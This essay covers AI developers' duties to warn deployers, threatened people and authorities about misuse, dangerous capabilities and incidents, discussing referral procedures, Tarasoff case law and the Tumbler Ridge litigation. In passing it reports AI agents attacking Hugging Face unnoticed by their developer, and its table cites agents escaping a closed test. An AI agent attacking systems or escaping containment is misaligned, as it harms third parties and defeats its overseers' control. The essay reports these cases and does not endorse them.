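# When AI developers must warn deployers and authorities about misuse or dangerous capabilities

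## What developers might have to warn about, and whom they would warn

An AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and controls its release, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. A deployer is another company or public body that offers or uses a product containing the model, such as a tutoring app or a hospital's booking service. The developer often learns of a danger first because it tests each model before anyone else can use it, and conversations with the model usually pass through the developer's computers.

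Lawyers and ethicists have long asked when someone who knows of a danger to others must warn of it. They have asked this about therapists whose patients threaten to kill, manufacturers whose products catch fire, and police forces that know of a rapist in a district. The question is newer for AI developers, whose position is unusual because they receive confidences, as a therapist does, and also know the defects of a product, as a manufacturer does.

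### Users, models and events

A developer may learn that someone is using a model to cause or prepare harm, which is misuse. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as intentional, excluding accidents and incompetence. But intention is the hardest thing for a developer to see. A novelist, a frightened pupil and someone planning an attack may use the same words to ask how a past shooting unfolded.

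Developers might have to warn about a dangerous capability, which is something a model can do that could enable severe harm, even if nobody has yet used it that way. Helping someone make a nerve agent would be one example. Developers test for such capabilities before release. In *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI placed capability and safety tests, together with "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), between the end of training and the launch. Several large developers also publish in advance the levels of ability that they will treat as dangerous, so that test results can be compared with them. Anderljung and Hazell thought developers were "in a privileged position" to make these assessments and to inform society of the results. They added that nobody should expect the tests to be complete, because the uses of a general-purpose model are hard to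 foresee.

The remaining kind of knowledge is of incidents, which are events in which a model's behaviour, or the theft or misuse of a model, has caused harm or come close to it. Developers learn of incidents from their logs, security monitoring or victims' complaints. The victim may well find out before the developer does. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, OpenAI did not realise that its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had attacked the model-hosting firm Hugging Face until Hugging Face made the attack public.

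A developer can learn of an incident, a dangerous user and a dangerous capability from a single episode, as when a criminal uses its model to break into a clinic and so shows that the model can do it. Warning about the incident involves the least guesswork, because it has already happened and logs can often prove it. Warning about the user means predicting what one person might do, while warning about the capability means predicting what unknown people might do with it, and they may also need laboratory skills and materials that no model supplies.

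### From an automated flag to the police

Warnings about users have the most settled procedure. OpenAI described its version in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It starts with automated screening, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), larger reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, described in *Building safeguards for Claude*. It can run several classifiers at once during a conversation, each a version of Claude that checks for a specific type of violation.

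At OpenAI, a trained reviewer then looks at the flagged passage, the conversation around it and the account's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or escalate the case. OpenAI closes the user's account for a serious breach and looks for the user's other accounts. The user can appeal. Most cases end there, between the company and the user. Staff investigate a limited number more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk and consulting mental-health and behavioural experts about hard cases. When the conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

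A report that a developer makes on its own initiative, without a court order, is a referral. The reporting threshold is how likely and how severe the harm must be before the developer makes one. OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible, reasoning that a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI had flagged the account of the person who later carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia but, as Business Today reported in *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*, did not alert police because the conversations did not meet its threshold.

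Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, describes a case in Lee County, Florida, using the arrest report and court records. On 26 September 2026, a user wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and a message the next day allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers reported her. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and the court records list a felony charge dated 30 September. She said the conversation was a diary. The charge is for a written threat, so it shows that the authorities took her words seriously enough to prosecute, but not whether she would have acted on them.

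Few cases get that far. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. The total covers every kind of breach, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so most of the bans may have nothing to do with violence. Users lodged about 52,000 appeals and won about 1,700, or one in thirty. That rate is a poor measure of how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake, since the great majority of banned users never appealed.

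The figures on referrals are less complete. OpenAI said it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Without the number of flagged conversations, or of referrals that came to nothing, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's threshold for making a referral is high or low. OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and, as Engadget noted in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, to update it every six months.

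Figures on government requests don't show how often developers alert authorities on their own initiative, because they count requests that authorities make to developers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from authorities for January to June 2026, along with 146 requests for the content of conversations and 620 for other records. Anthropic's equivalent report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, and Tom's Hardware noted that the report leaves out the referrals Anthropic makes on its own.

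All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own machines. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download sees no conversations and has no accounts to close, but it can still know what its tests found and hear from a victim.

### Who can act on a warning

How useful a warning is depends on what its recipient can do. A deployer can add a filter, switch to another model or close a customer's account, and it may know the customer's name when the developer sees only text. Facts about the model itself also matter to deployers, because every app "inherits that model's baseline safety" (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026). Deployers can also pass warnings on. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build on its models, advises them to refer a case to emergency services when a child faces immediate harm.

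A threatened person who is warned can leave home, ask a court for protection, or give the police information that isn't in the messages. OpenAI's description of its procedure includes no step for contacting that person. Since July 2026, however, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). In letters to AI companies, a group of 21 American prosecutors asked them to report serious threats either to the police or to mental-health crisis teams (El Nuevo Día, *Fiscales de Estados Unidos quieren medidas para evitar que chatbots de IA*, 2026).

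Police are the most powerful recipient of a warning because they can identify, search and arrest people, and for the same reason a mistaken warning to them does the most harm. On 24 November 2026, a man in South Korea told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic passed his messages and user information to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help, and they traced him through his internet address. IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* that officers searched his flat on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby, and found no explosives. He said he had been joking. If so, the referral was a false positive, a warning about a person or event that posed no real danger. Part of the eight days between the message and the search was notification delay, the time between a developer's discovery of a danger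 and its warning to a given recipient, and the rest was police work in two countries.

Regulators and security agencies can compare reports from several developers, demand further tests and alert the operators of hospitals or power grids. Other developers can check their own models for the same weakness and watch for banned users who move to their services. Public warnings can help people avoid scams. In February 2026 OpenAI published a report on accounts it had banned. According to Reuters, in *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), these included accounts run by romance scammers and people posing as law firms, and others linked to Chinese law enforcement. Someone who has read about the fake law firms may not pay one. But publication also informs the scammers, and a detailed public account of a model's dangerous ability could attract people who want to use it.

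The table gives an example for each pairing of knowledge and recipient. Most are invented.

| Recipient | Fact about a user | Fact about a model | Fact about an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | A customer of its app wants help with stalking | The new model gives weapons advice that the old one refused | A thief has used the deployer's access key |
| Threatened person or firm | A man writes that he will kill his former wife | – | An AI agent has copied files from the firm's servers |
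| Police | A woman writes that she will attack a sheriff's office | – | An intruder has stolen the model |
| Regulator or security agency | Hackers who work for a foreign state hold accounts | The model can find unknown flaws in banking software | Agents have got out of a closed test |
| Other developers | A banned fraud ring is looking for a new chatbot | One form of words defeats the safeguards of many models | Agents got out through a flaw in widely used software |
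| Public | Romance scammers write their messages with a chatbot | Test results appear with a new model | The developer explains a break-in and its cause |

Two cells are empty because a bare capability has no suspect for the police to look for and no particular victim to protect.

### Four meanings of "must"

A moral duty to warn depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, how easily a warning could prevent it, and how the warning would affect a user whose private words are shared with strangers. These reasons apply regardless of the law. Nobody enforces the moral duty, and reasonable people weigh the reasons differently.

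Courts can impose a duty to warn after harm has happened, so a developer has to guess beforehand whether it has one. An injured person sues, and the court decides whether the developer owed that person a duty of care and whether a careful company would have given a warning.

Statutes require reports for certain categories chosen by legislatures. American companies that find images of child sexual abuse on their services must report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that passes reports to police. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a commentary from a service that tracks company policies, cites the provision as Section 2258A of Title 18 of the federal code. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would make about 300 of them for each referral to the police over violence. Part of the gap must arise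 because software can match known images but has no comparable way to identify intentions. The law also leaves the company less to decide when it finds such images. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, also requires reports of certain AI incidents.

When a company promises to warn, it sets its own duty and can later change it. OpenAI once said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it "may refer" a case to the police if its reviewers concluded that a user was about to cause someone else serious physical harm. By April 2026 the wording was "we notify law enforcement". The second version sounds firmer, but OpenAI's own staff still judge whether a risk is imminent and credible, and El Nuevo Día reported in December that the company had no mandatory policy for alerting police to users who indicate a plan to hurt others. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by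 Tom's Hardware, says that disclosure "may occur" where it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. That wording lets the company disclose, but a threatened person could not cite it as a commitment to do so.

A hypothetical case shows how widely the answers can differ. A man uses a fitness app that runs on a developer's model. Over three weeks he writes that his former business partner, whom he names, will regret ruining him. He asks when the offices on her street close and how long an ambulance takes to get there. The developer's software flags him, and a reviewer estimates a one-in-twenty chance of an attack.

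On many moral views the developer should telephone the woman today, because a one in twenty chance that she will be killed is high and a call takes little effort. Others might hesitate because nineteen in twenty men in the same position are angry but harmless. The developer has promised to tell the police of risks that are imminent and credible. Its reviewer finds this risk credible but sees no sign of a date, so under the promise the developer closes the man's account and does not tell the police. The statutes in force cover abuse images and certain AI incidents. He has sent no image and the model has done nothing unusual, so the statutes do not require a report to anyone. A court will consider the case only if he attacks her. A jury may then consider, two years later, whether a careful company would have told her, the police or the owner of the app.

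If the user then uploads one illegal image of a child, the developer must report him to NCMEC, even though the danger to his former partner may not have changed.

### What the evidence can establish

Statutes and judgments show what a developer has to do and what it risks by not warning, but they cannot show whether developers comply. Published promises also cannot show whether developers keep them, unless someone audits them.

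Records of actual cases show what a developer knew, whom it told and how long it took, but they are a skewed sample. A case becomes public when police make an arrest or search a home, or when people die and their families sue. Referrals that police drop, and flagged users who are never reported and harm nobody, get no press coverage. Tom's Hardware described the Florida conversation as at least the third of its type to reach police since August, far fewer than the 200 referrals OpenAI made in a single quarter. Cases can therefore prove that a particular failure or false positive is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common either is.

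A stricter reporting rule might prevent attacks, but it might also overwhelm the police with false positives or lead dangerous users to say less. Neither the wording of the rule nor any single case can show which effect is largest. Estimating the effects requires data from places or periods with different rules, or a mathematical model whose assumptions readers can inspect.

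## What court-made law says about warning third parties

Under common law, which judges build up case by case, someone who learns that a stranger is in danger generally has no legal duty to rescue or warn, even if a warning would be easy. The default is the same for a developer whose reviewers read a threat in a chat, so anyone who sues the developer over the harm that followed has to show that an exception applies.

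The general rule that people have no duty to warn others of danger from a third party comes from an old distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the leading American case on warning the victim of someone else's violence, the majority of the Supreme Court of California called this rule morally questionable. It said the rule had survived because judges found it hard to write a workable duty for cases where fifty bystanders all fail to help, so they kept the rule and added exceptions.

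### Relationships, created dangers and undertakings

The usual guide to the exceptions is the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law on civil wrongs, which many courts follow. Under section 315, a duty can come from a special relationship with the dangerous person that "imposes a duty upon the actor to control the third person's conduct", or from one with the potential victim that "gives to the other a right of protection". California courts had relied on such relationships to allow claims against parents for not warning a babysitter about their violent child, and against the state for not warning foster parents about a dangerous ward.

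Under Section 321, someone who later realises that his act "has created an unreasonable risk of causing physical harm to another" must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if he acted innocently. Courts also expect care from people who might help someone else do harm. *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh in The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of negligent entrustment, which includes lending a car to a driver known to be reckless.

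Under Section 324A, a person who takes on a service that he should recognise as necessary for someone else's safety can be liable for performing it carelessly. The plaintiff must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over another person's duty to the victim, or that somebody relied on the service and harm followed. In an earlier California case, a sheriff promised to warn a particular person before releasing a dangerous prisoner but failed to do so. The release led to a death, and the court allowed a claim.

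When no precedent fits, judges weigh policy. The Tarasoff majority wrote that "legal duties are not discoverable facts of nature." California's courts consider how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with it, how much blame the defendant deserves, whether a duty would prevent future harm, and how much it would burden the defendant and the community. A plaintiff can therefore argue for a new duty without finding an earlier case about software.

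### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should be in a mental hospital under observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help, first orally and then by letter. Officers took Poddar into custody, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Harvey Powelson, the head of psychiatry, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, and told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes and to take no action to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

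The court had only to decide whether Tarasoff's parents could sue if these allegations were true, and the majority held that they could. A therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, or who should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim against such danger". Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Moore had told the police, but the claim could still proceed because the therapists knew that Poddar had been released and had not warned Tarasoff.

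The police owed Tatiana Tarasoff no warning because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. Yet the officers had heard about the danger and had held Poddar in custody. The case therefore weakens the argument that a developer has a duty to warn just because it knows of a threat and has some power to act on it.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that psychiatrists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority answered that therapists only had to use ordinary professional skill, and that a judgment shown by hindsight to be wrong was not enough to prove negligence. It thought the harm a mistaken warning might do to a patient was "uncertain and conjectural" compared with the danger to a victim's life. It also thought warning someone was much less drastic than locking the patient up.

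The therapists also argued that patients would not speak freely if they feared exposure. The majority replied that California's legislature had already removed the courtroom privilege for a dangerous patient's words where disclosure was necessary to prevent harm, and it concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." It did not want therapists to report threats routinely, since patients carry out few of them, and it told therapists to disclose no more than the danger required.

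Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because Moore and his colleagues had in fact predicted the killing. He wrote that holding therapists liable when they merely "should have" predicted a killing would take the court into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

Justice Clark dissented. He expected the new duty to keep potentially violent people away from treatment, make those who did come less candid, and destroy the trust that therapy depends on. Some people would then commit attacks that treatment would have prevented, causing "a net increase in violence". Psychiatrists afraid of being sued would also commit more patients to hospital. Clark cited an estimate that as many as twenty harmless people were already locked up for every one who would be violent. He also described a study of 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a Supreme Court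 decision led to their transfer to ordinary hospitals, only seven committed or threatened acts serious enough to send them back in the first year.

The study is good evidence that experts can overpredict violence, but its subjects were already in institutions, unlike an outpatient who had just announced a plan to kill someone. Clark's larger prediction and the majority's confidence that therapy would survive were both claims about how patients and doctors would behave. Neither side had results from a state with such a duty, so their arguments could settle who may sue whom but not whether warnings save lives. Researchers have since tried to measure that effect.

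### Who counts as an identifiable victim

A federal appeals court extended the duty in *Jablonski by Pahls v. United States* (1983), so that a hospital could be liable even if its doctors had heard no threat and nobody had named a victim. Philip Jablonski killed the woman he lived with after doctors examined him at a veterans' hospital. He had made no specific threat against her to the doctors. The hospital had not obtained his earlier medical records, which described violence towards his former wife, and had not passed on a police warning to the psychiatrist who saw him. The court reasoned that the records would have pointed to the woman he lived with as a likely target.

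California's legislature narrowed this duty in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect someone from a patient's violence only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. That is close to Mosk's position, since a therapist who hears no threat no longer has to guess whether the patient is dangerous. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

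In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeals court held that a close relative's message to a therapist can count as a communication from the patient if the relative passed it on to help with the treatment. The patient, a former police officer, had told his father that he was thinking of harming his ex-girlfriend's new partner, and the father told the therapist. The patient later killed the man. Under the ruling, the therapist could not defend himself simply by saying that the patient had never made the threat to him directly.

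Other states have reached different answers. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Anat Lior (2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that allow them to disclose a threat but don't require it, and four that do neither.

### How far a developer resembles a therapist

Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, wants courts to consider a similar duty for AI companies. It would apply only to conversations that automated systems have already flagged as dangerous. A company might meet it by restricting the account or, in extreme cases, by alerting the authorities or an emergency contact the user had chosen. She favors this approach partly because a court could ask what people at the company knew and did without first deciding whether a chatbot is a "product" or working out what went wrong inside the model.

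The hardest thing for a plaintiff to prove is a relationship like the one between clinician and patient. A patient asks a clinician for treatment, and the clinician takes responsibility for his care, whereas a chatbot user accepts terms of service, and in most cases no employee reads what he writes. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the attacker. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the company's reply that neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

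The Tarasoff majority drew on cases about hospitals, parents and a sheriff, which weakens that reply because a psychotherapist's licence cannot be the only source of such a duty. And because section 43.92 limits the liability of psychotherapists, it may not protect a company that is not one if a court does find a duty. OpenAI has a better argument from the court's treatment of the campus police, who knew about Poddar but owed no duty. If opening an account were enough to create a special relationship, email providers would have one with all their users too.

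Therapy apps are an easier case. Volokh is sceptical of *Tarasoff*, but he thinks a court could plausibly extend it to AI psychotherapists. The duty might then fall on the deployer that markets the app, even when the developer's software flags the threat.

A developer's ability to foresee violence is also open to dispute. The developer has a verbatim record of what the user wrote, which few therapists have, but its reviewers never meet the user. Lior concedes that even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence and that reviewers may lack the expertise to do so. There is also not yet a profession of chat reviewers whose ordinary skill a jury could use to judge what a company should have noticed.

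Plaintiffs have a stronger case when staff recognised a danger, as the Tumbler Ridge families say two OpenAI employees did before the company decided not to call the police. In Tarasoff, Powelson similarly overruled Moore, and the California court let the claim against the university proceed. But an employee can recommend calling the police as a precaution without having predicted an attack, and OpenAI maintains that the threat fell below its reporting threshold.

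Many threatening chats have no identifiable victim. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI told the court that none of the attacker's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Under a rule like California's, that could defeat the claim. A plaintiff can answer that when no target is named, the company should still call the police. Lior notes that some courts have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer link to the victim. The fitness app case, in which a man named his former business partner, would satisfy either test, but a case in which a user writes that he hates crowds and has bought a rifle might not satisfy either.

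*Tarasoff* is little help with dangerous capabilities, since a test result points to no dangerous person with whom the developer has a relationship.

A developer's limited control over its users is a weaker argument against a duty to warn than it may first appear. A developer can close an account, but it cannot take away a gun, and the user may come back, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did when she opened a second account after OpenAI banned her first. Poddar's therapists also had little control over him as an outpatient, but they did not need control to give a warning. Closing an account can even leave the developer in a worse position, because it may no longer see what the user plans next.

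Lior thinks the case for a duty to warn is stronger for AI companies than for therapists. Therapists must break a professional promise of confidentiality to warn someone, whereas AI companies, she writes in Fortune (2026), operate under much weaker confidentiality rules. But Clark feared that people would stop confiding, and a chatbot user who expects a visit from the police may do so whether or not a statute protects his words. The Tarasoff majority could also point to a legislature that had already weighed privacy against danger for therapy. An equivalent decision about chatbot conversations is harder to find.

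Lior is most cautious about the difference in scale. *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, a shorter version of her argument published by VOX-Pol, compares a therapist's dozens of patients with the hundreds of millions of people who use AI platforms. At that scale, even a small error rate would produce many false positives, and a broad duty could encourage surveillance of everyone else. It could also encourage companies to monitor less, because a company that knows nothing is harder to sue. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense when the danger is so well known. She may be right about a company that switches off its classifiers after a lawsuit, but deliberate ignorance would be much harder to prove against one that never built them.

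Limiting the duty to flagged conversations would reduce unnecessary warnings but not eliminate them. If a company must pay damages for failing to warn but not for warning by mistake, it has reason to forward any flag that a jury might later find alarming. The Tarasoff majority accepted unnecessary warnings as "a reasonable price to pay" for lives saved, but it was thinking of therapists who knew their patients.

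### When the chatbot has helped

A chatbot may have contributed to the harm by explaining how to build a weapon or encouraging a delusion, whereas Poddar's therapists heard his threat but did nothing to help him carry it out. A plaintiff who can prove that the developer's product contributed to the harm has less need to show a special relationship. Section 321 could also apply to a developer that releases a model in good faith and then finds that it gives dangerous help.

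A developer might meet its duty of reasonable care without reporting to the police, by making the model refuse or by withdrawing it. Causation is also difficult to establish, since the user may have been able to find the same information elsewhere. The Tarasoff court considered whether the parents could use section 321 against the police and decided that this would raise "difficult problems of causation and of public policy". Volokh worries about how far the principle would extend. A car also contributes to the harm when its driver is drunk, so a court applying the same principle might expect the manufacturer to monitor drivers and report the erratic ones.

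### Whether a promise to report creates a duty

Under the undertaking theory, plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI, by screening and publishing a policy on referrals, took on the task of protecting possible victims and must now do so with care, even if it could lawfully have done nothing.

Section 324A makes this difficult. A company that scans chats may be enforcing its own rules rather than performing a safety service for someone else. Liability also requires that the careless screening left the victim worse off or that someone relied on the screening. If reviewers read a threat and do nothing, the victim is in the same danger as if nobody had looked. Few people would skip a precaution because of a policy on a company's website. The sheriff, by contrast, made his promise about one known prisoner to one person, who had good reason to rely on it.

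Timing is a further obstacle in the Tumbler Ridge cases. After the shooting in February 2026, OpenAI committed to notifying authorities about credible threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Nobody could have relied on that commitment when the company closed the attacker's first account in June 2025. The reliance argument may be stronger in a future case, particularly if a developer had told police or a government to expect such reports and they had planned around them.

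A promise to one threatened person would be stronger still. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to stop her former boyfriend from using ChatGPT, which she said he had used to harass her. *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), her filing, says that OpenAI's lawyers offered to suspend his account during a review and take some steps to stop him opening others, but would not commit to notifying other victims or working with the police. If a company made such an offer and then carelessly restored the man's access, the woman could argue that it had made her a specific promise. She would still have to show that she relied on it, for instance by not moving house, or that the company had increased her danger.

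The theory would also give companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that says it "may" refer a case undertakes less than one that says it will, and a company that publishes no policy undertakes least. Courts could reduce this effect by looking at what a company does, since it would be hard to deny years of screening and referrals. Even then, the duty would probably cover only the screening and referrals the company had taken on. A plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI's staff applied the company's own test carelessly, and could not rely on showing that a different test would have been wiser.

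### What courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no known ruling had decided whether an AI company has a duty to warn third parties about a user. The Tumbler Ridge litigation, 41 suits before federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in California, could produce one. In November, OpenAI asked her to dismiss all the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

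Corley may never decide whether California law imposes a duty. OpenAI had asked for the cases to go to British Columbia, whose courts it called best suited to assess "issues of British Columbia law and public policy", according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Infobae gives 17 December as the hearing date for that request. *Tarasoff* does not bind courts in British Columbia. If Corley keeps the cases and finds a duty under California law, California's state courts could still disagree with her.

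In her order of 3 December, the judge refused to keep the attacker's entire chat history sealed. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she also found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law against disclosing users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. That weakens one possible excuse for not warning anyone, but she did not find that OpenAI should have given a warning, or even that the Act can never apply.

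In the San Francisco case, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the former boyfriend's account locked until a hearing on 6 May (*ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The order shows that a judge can make a developer restrain a user for someone else's safety, at least for three weeks. It was not a final decision on liability, however, and it did not require OpenAI to warn anyone. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh asked whether a court could cut someone off from Gmail in the same way, and pointed out that the former boyfriend could not defend his right to speak because he was not a party to the case.

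Another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused in 2026 to pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI while similar cases went through the state courts. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between a user who is a danger to himself and one who is a danger to others. On that view, a company that missed signs of suicide in one user's chats did not necessarily have notice that another user might kill.

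## Warning the companies that build on a model

A deployer can test a model before using it in a product, but cannot inspect its training or read the developer's internal test results. The makers of a homework app might test a thousand questions about history and algebra without finding out that the model also gives useful advice on poisons. If they did find out, they could add a filter but not retrain the model. Every other product built on the model may have the same flaw, and often only the developer knows enough to warn all the companies that make them.

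Because *Tarasoff* concerns dangerous people and not flawed products, the closest legal comparison here is with manufacturers.

### Dangers known at sale and dangers found later

A manufacturer must warn buyers of hidden dangers it knows about when it sells a product. Under New Hampshire law, this duty covers every reasonably foreseeable use, not only the intended ones (*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2012). An AI developer can easily foresee that people will ask a shop's chatbot about things the shop does not sell.

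Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) covers warnings after the sale. It makes a seller liable for harm to persons or property if a reasonable seller would have given a later warning and this one did not. It can apply even if the product was not defective when sold, which matters for a model that passed every test available at its launch. A reasonable seller would give the warning if four conditions hold:

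1. The seller knows, or ought to know, of a substantial risk that the product will injure people or damage property.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they do not know of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The four conditions are meant to limit a duty that worried manufacturers. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) quotes commentators who called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty", because a company might have to keep track of everything it had ever sold. A judge must therefore check for evidence of all four conditions before a jury hears the claim.

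In the New Hampshire case, Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Textron, the manufacturer, had sold the car in 2001 to a dealer, which leased it to the racetrack. Three years before Jenks's fall, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the information on within the company. Textron argued that the racetrack's staff already knew of the danger. The judge replied that the second condition depends on what a reasonable seller would assume, not on what the victim actually knew. Citing 16 decisions from elsewhere, he predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would adopt section 10. He let the claim go to trial without deciding whether Textron was liable.

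A developer could make the same mistake if its legal department received a researcher's report of a flaw but didn't pass it to the staff who deal with deployers. The developer would also struggle to excuse its silence by showing that one deployer's engineers had heard rumours of the flaw.

The rule varies by state. New Jersey expects manufacturers to take reasonable steps to notify purchasers and consumers of a newly discovered danger, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, and Ohio has a statute on the subject. Section 10 also covers only harm to persons or property, so a deployer that lost only money when it had to close its app for a month would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer.

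### When warning the deployer is enough

Developers can seldom contact the people who use a deployer's app. For prescription drugs, American courts generally let the manufacturer warn the doctor instead of each patient, because the doctor understands the drug, knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe it. Many courts similarly let a supplier of industrial materials rely on a knowledgeable buyer to protect the buyer's own workers and customers, if that reliance is reasonable.

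A hospital with a clinical safety team is in a similar position to the doctor, because the team can send questions to a nurse once the developer has told it which ones the model answers badly. A two-person start-up that forwards whatever its users type is much less like a doctor. Courts have refused to apply the drug rule to some mass vaccination programmes because no doctor weighed the risk for each patient, and most chatbots also have nobody between the model and the user. The hospital's staff are experts in medicine, not in the model, so even there the developer has a good argument under this rule only if it has told them what it knows.

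A developer might instead argue that its model is only a component of someone else's product. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the maker of a motor built into a ventilator had no post-sale duty to warn the ventilator's users of a possible fire hazard. The ruling would help a developer sued by an app's users, but it would help less against a deployer that had never heard of the flaw, because it concerned a duty to the ventilator's users, not to the ventilator's manufacturer.

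### Whether a hosted model is a product

Most deployers use a model by sending text to the developer's computers and getting text back, without ever receiving a copy of the model. This looks more like a service than a sale, and product liability law traditionally covers only products.

A federal court in Florida considered this objection in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother blamed a chatbot's design for the death of her 14-year-old son. The company called its chatbot a service, but the court treated it as a product for her claims about design defects (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). According to Mondaq's *AI Product Liability*, the court also let claims proceed against a supplier of the underlying technology, which is relevant to developers whose models run inside other companies' apps.

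Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reads it as rejecting the argument that software and AI tools are outside product law by definition. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defence side, says the question remained open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits. In a group of California suits, OpenAI has since described ChatGPT as a "software based service". According to the National Law Review, that label would be decisive if a court accepted it.

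It might decide the strict liability claims, but it would not rule out other claims. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm or property damage, whether they supply a product or a service. Some of the decisions cited in the golf car case based the post-sale duty on ordinary negligence. Supplying a service can also create additional duties. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a suit filed in March 2026 in which the insurer Nippon Life treats OpenAI as a service provider subject to professional liability.

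Hosting also weakens the practical reasons for not warning deployers. The developer knows which accounts use the model and can write to them, so the second and third conditions of section 10 are easy to meet. The developer also supplies the model anew each day, so a deployer could argue that a developer that finds a flaw in March and still offers the model in April is selling something it already knows to be dangerous.

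### What the EU's AI Act makes developers tell deployers

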